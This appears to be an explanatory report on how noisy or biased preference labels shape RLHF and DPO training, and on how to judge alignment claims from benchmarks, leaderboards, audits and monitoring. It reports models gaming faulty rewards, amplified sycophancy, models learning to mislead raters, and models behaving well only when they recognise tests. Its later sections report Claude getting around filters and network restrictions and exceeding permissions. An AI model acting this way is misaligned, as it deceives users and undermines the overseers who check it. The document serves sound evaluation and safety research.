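Wang and colleagues flipped labels in two public datasets, one of chatbot replies and one of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained two small models on the altered data with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred each model's replies after this training to its replies before.

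| Model and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, chatbot replies | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, chatbot replies | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Even the models trained on the worst labels learned something that GPT-5 rated favorably. The true error rates were higher than those in the column headings, because the original labels already contained mistakes. If raters had mislabeled 16% of the pairs, which would explain 73% agreement, flipping 40% of the labels at random would raise the error rate to 43%.

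Reward models sometimes did worse. The researchers also had each starting model write 20 replies and used a reward model to pick the best. With 40% of the chatbot labels flipped, the reply picked from Qwen's 20 beat Qwen's default reply only 43.9% of the time, so the developer would have done better without the reward model.

An older study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), found that performance falls faster as noise increases. An extra 10 points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. The formula predicts this pattern, since the number of labels needed rises slowly at first and then very fast.

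"Noise" means different things in different studies. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, about half of which still favor the correct response, so replacing 50% of the labels is similar to flipping 25%. Its reward model scored 80.4% on a standard test with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half replaced and 53.2% with all replaced. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in safety preference data. It found that every training method got worse and that plain DPO was highly sensitive to the flips, though its researchers were promoting a rival to DPO.

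No flip rate is safe for every model. The evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check, such as a maths answer key, supplies the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checks. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that tolerance varied sharply between models and subjects. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that RLVR is robust to such errors at all, and argues that one earlier result looked good because many of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

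### How training magnifies a bias

Now suppose that raters like flattery, for reasons covered earlier, and the reward model learns to give flattering replies a constant bonus $b$. Its score is the reply's true quality $q$ plus the bonus:

$$r = q + b f$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a flattering reply and 0 for any other. Suppose flattering replies are half a point worse than sound ones, and the bonus is one point. The bonus then raises how often raters choose the flattering reply over the sound one from 38% to 62%. A million more labels would make the estimate of that 62% more precise but wouldn't remove the bonus, because the same liking for flattery would affect every new label.

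Training then turns a modest preference for flattery into frequent flattery. The best solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the flattering reply's lead in score over a sound one, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $e$ is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The results below assume that 20% of replies flatter before training and that a sound reply scores zero.

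| Penalty $\beta$ | Flattering replies | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 29% | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 40% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 97% | +0.49 | −0.49 |

A developer who watched only the learned score would see steady progress. The same thing can happen with length or formatting. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a temporary change in raters that moves a preference from 50% to 53%. That is a gap of only 0.12 points in the learned score, but at $\beta = 0.1$ a model that started from an even split would write the favoured kind of reply 77% of the time.

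Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model method used for InstructGPT.) Under light training, agreement with users' false beliefs increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Under heavy training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and 10% score 4. Agreeing replies then average only 0.4, and lighter training ($\beta = 5$) makes them slightly rarer. Heavier training ($\beta = 1$) makes them more common because the rare high scorers dominate, and comparing average scores would miss this problem.

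Reward models also make random mistakes about particular replies, and training reinforces the replies they overrate, because it favors the highest scores. More labels reduce those mistakes but not the bonus for flattery.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they always knew the right answer, and put different faults into the program that gave the rewards.

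Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. A systematic fault that rejected correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Faults that rewarded wrong answers did more harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the program rewarded any reply containing "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under correct rewards. When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something that looked like computer code and then make up its output.

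The initial error rate didn't predict these results. Training could collapse even when the program at first rewarded very few wrong answers, because the model learned to produce more of them. These were small models doing arithmetic, and preference labels are more complex than a keyword. But a developer who measures a judge's accuracy before training should expect the same problem. An error that affects one reply in a thousand at that point may affect most replies once training rewards it.

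### Learning to sound right

Labels based on how convincing an answer sounds could teach a model to persuade people instead of being correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happened in two tasks. In the first, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on human judgments of such arguments, and another used one trained on general chatbot preferences. In the second, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each one, which was roughly how human raters checked them.

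The researchers then hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. They sampled 250 questions for each task and collected judgments of replies from before and after training. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong replies that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
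| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the replies more accurate. Raters spent at least as long on replies written after training as on earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazy. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests raters thought of.

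*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later found serious problems in the reading experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model's input did not include the story. Neither the answering model nor the reward model could learn much about correctness, so training could reward little except persuasion.

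The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed low. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the faults alone can't explain it. The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human ratings.

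Wen's team defended the design as realistic in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They pointed out that cutting long texts is common in training software, and said they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. But the raters in their experiment could consult the story, so the reward model had less information than the raters it stood in for.

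The programming result has held up better. The software cut off about a third of the problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. Together, the experiments suggest that a model can learn to persuade when its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

### The GPT-4o update

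OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is an example from a product with 500 million weekly users. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

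An invented example shows how changes that each look harmless could together do this. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering reply and user feedback adds two. With weights of 80% for the main signal and 20% for user feedback, flattery lowers the score by 0.4 points. Moving 10 percentage points of weight to user feedback reduces the penalty to 0.1. Moving another 10 turns it into a gain of 0.2, and training begins to increase flattery.

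OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model based on the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

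The user trial was a weak check on the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between replies, and how much people used the model. If people rate flattery highly, a more flattering model does better in both training and the trial.

The cause is still uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Neither account reports retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which could have separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

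### Training on a model's labels

A developer who replaces human raters with a model judge also passes on the judge's preferences to the model being trained. In Soumik's experiment, four of the five judges favored markdown formatting much more than people did. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people's preference corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.3 points, and those four judges' preferences correspond to bonuses between 1.0 and 3.5 points. A reward model trained on pairs labeled by one of those judges would learn the larger bonus, and training on its rewards would magnify the preference for markdown.

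A consistent judge can also make a model's replies less varied. Suppose 70% of people prefer a secular reply to a bereaved user and 30% prefer a religious one. If the model starts by writing both equally often, training on everyone's labels at $\beta = 1$ leaves it writing 70% secular replies and 30% religious ones. Training instead on labels from a judge that picks the secular reply 97% of the time would leave only 3% religious replies. Training on human labels can reduce variety too. At $\beta = 0.5$, the 70–30 split becomes about 84–16.

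Some judges have faults that are easy to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve replies that opened as if they were about to reason. After a model was trained against that judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Judges can also get worse as the model they grade gets better. One judge that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers, but only 17% of a stronger model's.

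AI labels can sometimes compete with human ones. In Bai and colleagues' work on Constitutional AI, crowd workers compared the finished models and judged those trained on AI labels for harmlessness to be less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. But the human labels had rewarded evasive replies, while the final comparison favoured less evasive ones. Better instructions may therefore explain much of the improvement, and the result doesn't establish that the AI was a better judge of harm.

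The evidence is weaker when another model compares the replies. Wang and colleagues also used plain DPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. GPT-5 chose the trained models' replies over those of the starting models 65.4% and 56.3% of the time. This suggests that labels from one OpenAI model can train a system to produce replies that another OpenAI model favours, though preference leakage could account for part of the result.

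#### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A model can also pass a trait to another model through text that never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too. The effect depended on the teacher and student being developed from the same base model.

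That condition is easy to meet by accident. A developer might use thousands of corrections written by its current chatbot to train the next version from the same base model. Removing every correction that mentions an unwanted trait might not stop the trait from spreading. Using a teacher with a different base model would reduce this risk, but that teacher would have its own biases.

In the numbers experiment, the student imitated text, so the result doesn't measure how much a bare preference label could transmit. Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. The paper focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o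 and GPT-4.1 models.

### Comparing the remedies

**Relabelling** removes random mistakes, but it can be expensive. Suppose raters flip 25% of labels and the developer can afford 9,000 labels. If three raters label each of 3,000 pairs, their majority vote would be wrong about 16% of the time. By the formula for random flips, those 3,000 majority labels are worth about 1,400 perfect ones, while single labels on 9,000 different pairs are worth 2,250. Relabelling only doubtful or important pairs usually makes more sense. To correct a mistake that raters share, the second rater needs knowledge that the first one lacked, such as a doctor's knowledge of aspirin.

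**Filtering** removes pairs on which a model disagrees with the label. Suppose 20% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the filtering model picks the better reply 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. It would remove 1,600 wrong labels and 1,600 right ones, and 6% of the remaining 6,800 would be wrong. But suppose each of 1,000 pairs has a worse, flattering reply, which raters choose in 600 pairs and the filter prefers 80% of the time. The filter would keep 480 of the wrong labels and 80 of the right ones, so the share of wrong labels would rise from 60% to 86%.

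**Noise-aware losses** change the penalty used in training. Wang and colleagues' version is equivalent, apart from a constant, to putting the flip formula inside the usual penalty, with $e$ again the flip rate:

$$-\log\left[e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})\right]$$

This penalty levels off as the model becomes more confident that a label is wrong, while the usual one grows without limit. A few flipped labels therefore can't dominate training. With 40% of the labels flipped, this penalty raised Llama's win rate on chatbot replies from 69.8% to 85.6%, and Qwen's on summaries from 54.5% to 71.3%. Robust DPO, an older method, subtracts the estimated effect of the flipped labels. It did almost as well on average with Llama, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it assumes a known flip rate.

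Wang and colleagues' claim that a developer can safely overestimate $e$ with their method holds only if every pair has one reply that everybody should prefer. If 30% of people really prefer reply A and the developer sets $e$ to 30%, the method treats all of them as mistaken and trains the model as if support for B were unanimous. The method also gives little weight to any label that strongly contradicts what the model has already learned. If the model has learned from parents that aspirin is safe, the method treats a doctor's correct label the same way as an accidental click.

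For yes/no rewards, a developer can apply the sensitivity and specificity correction to each reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this with a checker that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. A reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2), or 1.29, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14, so right answers receive an average reward of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0. Training with the corrected rewards worked nearly as well as training with perfect ones. However, the errors were random, and Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

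A known bias needs a more specific correction. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy more common. In the flattery example, subtracting half a point from the learned score of each flattering reply would keep the share of such replies at 20%, and subtracting the full one-point bonus would reduce it. The developer would need a reliable way to recognise flattery, which depends on the definitions discussed earlier.

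**Fresh human checks** can reveal biases that nobody anticipated. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. They add separate checks of correctness, and in their experiments, checking only part of the output reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

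The checks have to use replies from the newly trained model, because its mistakes may be rare or absent in the original data. The developer could sample 300 replies from before training and 300 from after, mix them, and have people judge them without knowing which are which. The judges need access to sources and enough time, and shouldn't see the reward model's scores. Samples of this size would easily detect a rise in flattering replies from 20% to 40%, since the margin of error on the increase is about 7 points. The developer can then add the new labels to the training data, train again and draw another sample, since the next version may raise its score in a different way.

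## Judging a claim about alignment that rests on labels

A developer can claim more than accurate labels support. Suppose doctors compare two models' replies to 1,000 questions from parents and choose model A's reply 600 times. The developer can report that these doctors preferred model A in 60% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. The labels don't support the much stronger claim that model A gives safe medical advice, because the doctors only said which reply was better. The table lists five claims, from weakest to strongest.

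| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These raters preferred model A | The number of comparisons, the instructions, and the rule for counting ties |
| A wider population would prefer it | Raters and prompts that represent that population, or weights that correct for the difference |
| The model meets this rubric on these prompts | A rubric that fits the quality named in the claim, and a grader whose errors the developer has measured |
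| It will do so in use | Prompts from real use, the same model version and tools, and monitoring after release |
| It is honest, or has safe aims | Evidence of why the model behaves well, as well as evidence that it does |

Evidence that a wider population would prefer a model doesn't show that the model meets a rubric. For example, most parents might like a reply that recommends aspirin for a child, even if the rubric counts that advice as unsafe.

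### Claims about what people prefer

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). The scores show which models the site's voters preferred on the prompts they chose to write. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular there, in which case a high score would be weaker evidence of what other people want.

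Small differences in score matter to companies because the leading models are close. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481 (Stanford HAI, 2026). These scores follow the chess rating scale, on which Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53% of comparisons.

Singh and colleagues argue that the site's rules distort even this ranking. They found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a margin of error of 21 points, the highest would be about 21 points too high on average.

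To test this on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the margins of error overlap and the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which of two scores to publish will choose the higher one, even if it is higher only by chance.

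The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues report in their summary that testing ten variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, but in their main text that testing 20 adds about 50. More variants should add more, so the two figures can't describe the same simulation. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A gain of 11 points is still larger than the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

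If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. That may be too few. If the chosen variant already had 2,000 votes from private testing and all votes count equally, half of the lead it gained by luck would remain when Arena removes the mark. Excluding the private votes would eliminate that lead immediately. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

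"The Leaderboard Illusion" also argues that companies with more data from Arena can train their models to suit its voters. In the paper's experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from nothing to 70% raised its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. This suggests that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without improving as much elsewhere. The experiment doesn't measure how far a model would rise on Arena's own leaderboard because, as Arena points out, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge instead of human voters.

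Another part of the dispute is mostly about what counts as an "open" model. Arena says the paper put open models' share of the site's data at only 8.8%, when the true figure is 40.9%. The paper's published version reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with public weights, or 38.6% together.

Both sides have a stake in the argument, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena is defending its own product. Arena says that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. Equal access would make the contest fairer, but every company could still test several variants and publish only the best score, which is partly due to luck.

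### Claims about passing a test

A claim based on a model passing a test is reliable only if the test accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified shows that experts can miss faults in a test. To make it, OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 programming problems in 2024, three engineers to each, and kept the 500 that seemed sound. A model solves a problem if its code passes a set of automatic checks.

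OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

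| Fault | Problems |
|---|---|
| The checks demand a detail that a correct solution doesn't need | 49 |
| The checks test for features that the description doesn't mention | 26 |
| Other | 7 |

In one problem, the checks required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description. A correct solution that used another name would have failed.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI checked only problems that a model had often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A model that scored well above 83.6% would probably have seen the answers.

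OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the test problems or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned an option from the software's later release notes. All the models that OpenAI probed, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems.

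By looking at failures, the audit could find checks that reject correct code, but it would have missed most checks that accept faulty code, since those would mostly be among the 362 problems that OpenAI didn't examine. Similarly, someone who audits a safety test by reviewing only the flagged replies will miss the harmful replies that the judge didn't flag.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, the company later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too.

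### When a judge flags nothing

A perfect safety score needs particular care. Suppose a model judge reads 3,000 replies to medical questions and flags none as dangerous. The true rate may not be zero. If a share $p$ of replies is dangerous and the judge catches them all, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

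If the judge catches only half of the dangerous replies, the limit doubles to about 0.2%. A chatbot that answers a million such questions a day could then give up to about 2,000 dangerous replies. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the product of the number of replies and the judge's sensitivity.

The developer also has to measure that sensitivity, and small samples make the estimate uncertain. If the judge caught 10 of 20 known dangerous replies, its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 27%, which would put the limit near 0.4%.

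A judge that flags nothing may be faulty. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, it should have flagged about 150 of the 3,000. If it flagged none, it is behaving differently from when the developer tested it, perhaps because a change to the prompt made it flag only blatant cases. The developer can check by hiding 50 known dangerous replies among the others and counting how many the judge flags.

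The calculation assumes that the 3,000 replies are independent. If the developer used 30 prompts and collected 100 replies to each, it has tested only 30 situations. Even if none of the replies were dangerous, up to about 10% of similar prompts could still trigger a dangerous one.

The 0.1% and 0.2% apply only to the kinds of prompt that were tested. If every test was a single question in English, the result doesn't cover long conversations or questions in Portuguese. Subject and format can both matter. Anthropic reports that in tests with several turns, Claude Opus 5.5 handled conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse.

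### Claims about real work: Anthropic's 26%

Labels taken from real activity avoid the problem of artificial test prompts, but someone still has to classify the activity. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to an index it built from Slack messages and other work records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

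The company used its own models to rate the work, so the 26% is a model judge's estimate of how much of the work a related model did. Suppose the true share of AL4 work is 20%, and the judge rates 90% of AL4 work and 10% of other work as AL4. The estimate would then be $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1$, or 26%.

The February figure is some evidence against such a large error, because it couldn't have been below 1% if the judge had been wrongly rating 10% of other work as AL4. But the judge's error rate may have risen since. More than 90% of the work is now at AL3 or above, so much of it may be close to the line between "collaborates" and "leads", where mistakes are easiest. The records may have changed too. If AI agents document their work more thoroughly than people do, a shift towards AI would look larger in the records than it was.

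Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it measures who does the work, not how fast or how well it gets done. Anthropic says in its system card for Opus 5.5, published the same month, that the model remains far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures don't show AI doubling the pace of development for a sustained period.

Anthropic acknowledges some of these weaknesses, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan for independent evaluators to work inside the company and monitor figures like this one. They could start by labelling 300 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing Claude's ratings. That would estimate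 the share to within about 5 percentage points and show how often Claude confuses AL3 with AL4. Until someone does this, the figures are reasonable evidence of a large increase but weak evidence that the share is 26% rather than 20% or 30%.

### Why labels can't establish safe aims

The strongest claims are about what a model is like, rather than what it did. Suppose one model behaves well everywhere and another behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the second model recognises every test, both give equally good replies in testing and receive the same labels. No analysis of those labels can tell the models apart, however many labels there are and however careful the raters were.

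Training rewards good behaviour in the situations that raters or judges see, so a model may learn to behave well only in those situations. The second model therefore needn't have a plan to deceive anyone.

More tests help if the model fails to recognise some of them. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the tests it doesn't recognise, and a perfect judge checks 3,000 tests and finds no misbehaviour. The last column shows how confident a reader who started at 50% should then be that the model behaves well everywhere.

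| Share of tests the second model would recognise | Chance that it passes all 3,000 | Confidence after a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 95% | 22% | 82% |
| 99% | 74% | 57% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

A perfect result is good evidence if the model can't easily recognise the tests as tests, but almost worthless if it can. Readers can't tell which is the case from the number of tests alone.

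Honesty has a similar problem, because raters can't see what a model believes. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 gave a confident answer despite being unsure. Some of those answers may have been right and so would pass a test of truthfulness. Detecting this requires a second measurement, such as asking the same question many times and comparing the model's stated confidence with how often its answer changes.

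### How other evidence narrows the gap

Varied tests make it harder for a model to pass by behaving well only in familiar situations. A developer can replay real conversations, remove details that look artificial, and check whether the model behaves differently when the prompt mentions an evaluation. These tests work only if the variations include whatever cue the model responds to, and nobody has a complete list of such cues.

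**Monitoring in use** covers situations that test designers didn't think of. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases from testing and internal use. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. The company judged the effects minimal and less severe than those of the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier.

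Monitoring gives direct evidence of what a model does in practice, but the monitor can also miss things. The system that watches Anthropic's research and engineering agents blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions in August 2026. That figure includes false alarms and leaves out anything the monitor missed, so it isn't the rate of misbehaviour. Mint reports that a separate system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a person. AI therefore selects the roughly one in 2,000 flagged records that people see.

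Monitoring also covers only situations that have already happened. In a 2025 test of models from two developers, Anthropic found no egregiously misaligned models, although every model it tested behaved worryingly in some simulations. It said the time those models had spent in public use gave "some assurance" against major surprises. A good record can't give much more assurance than that, because a model that would misbehave only with access to a power grid could behave well the whole time it was used as a homework helper.

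**Studying a model's internals** can test whether the model behaves better because it recognises a test, which is hard to discover by grading more replies. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, which suggests that recognising tests had made the model look slightly better than it was.

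The modest increase in misbehaviour is mildly reassuring, because most of the good behaviour didn't depend on the activity the researchers suppressed. But they may have suppressed only part of what the model uses to recognise a test. Interfering with a network can also cause misbehaviour by damaging it, so a convincing experiment would compare the result with that of equally strong interference with unrelated activity. Researchers have no accepted way to read a model's aims from its internals.

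Combining these methods helps most when they have different weaknesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way the company trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". However, two of them could share a weakness. If a model recognised tests, that could weaken both the assessment and the experience with earlier models, because both rely partly on testing. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

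### How system cards grade misbehaviour

Anthropic's system cards rely heavily on an "automated behavioral audit", in which an investigator model tries to provoke misbehaviour and a separate judge model grades the result. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the company ran 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator plays the user, invents the results of the tools the tested model tries to use, and can go back and try a different approach. The judge then scores the tested model's behaviour on about 30 qualities.

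The audit can find problems that a fixed list of prompts would miss, and it allows a fair comparison between models if the investigator and judge stay the same. But because the investigator is searching for failures, the share of sessions with misbehaviour doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. A better investigator would raise that share without any change in the tested model. Also, if each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, two equally good models would differ significantly on one or two of 30 qualities by chance.

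Anthropic has tested its Claude judges for one kind of bias, which is scoring a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it (*Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries). Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts with that label by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

This is a useful result, but a judge can favour its own family without being told who wrote the text, as the judges of medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* did. A stronger check would have people and judges from other companies grade the same transcripts with the model names removed, to see whether Claude's judge rates Claude unusually highly. The judge's sensitivity and specificity on each quality also matter. The executive summary for Opus 5 calls it Anthropic's most aligned model yet on this audit but gives no error rates for the judge.

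The Opus 5 card also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Claude may notice a gap in the argument, but it probably shares some blind spots with the judge. Tests by outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provide more independent evidence, but Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the card.

In July, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low. By September it had raised its rating to low for Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It did so even though Opus 5 had recently achieved its best scores on the audit. A reader should therefore treat a high audit score as one piece of evidence and check what has happened since.

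### A checklist for readers

1. What exactly does the headline claim, and would a weaker claim fit the labels better?
2. Who or what produced the labels, on which prompts, and with what instructions?
3. How many model variants, judges and scoring rules did the developer try, and did it publish all the results?
4. Did people check the grader on a random sample of this model's replies, including ones it passed? How often did it miss violations, and how often did it raise false alarms?
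5. If the reported rate is zero or close to it, how many separate situations did the test cover, and what upper limit does that allow?
6. Could the model have seen the test or its answers during training?
7. For a claim about use, do the prompts, tools and model version match the released product, and what has monitoring found since?
8. For a claim about honesty or safe aims, which result would have been different if the model behaved well only when it recognised a test?
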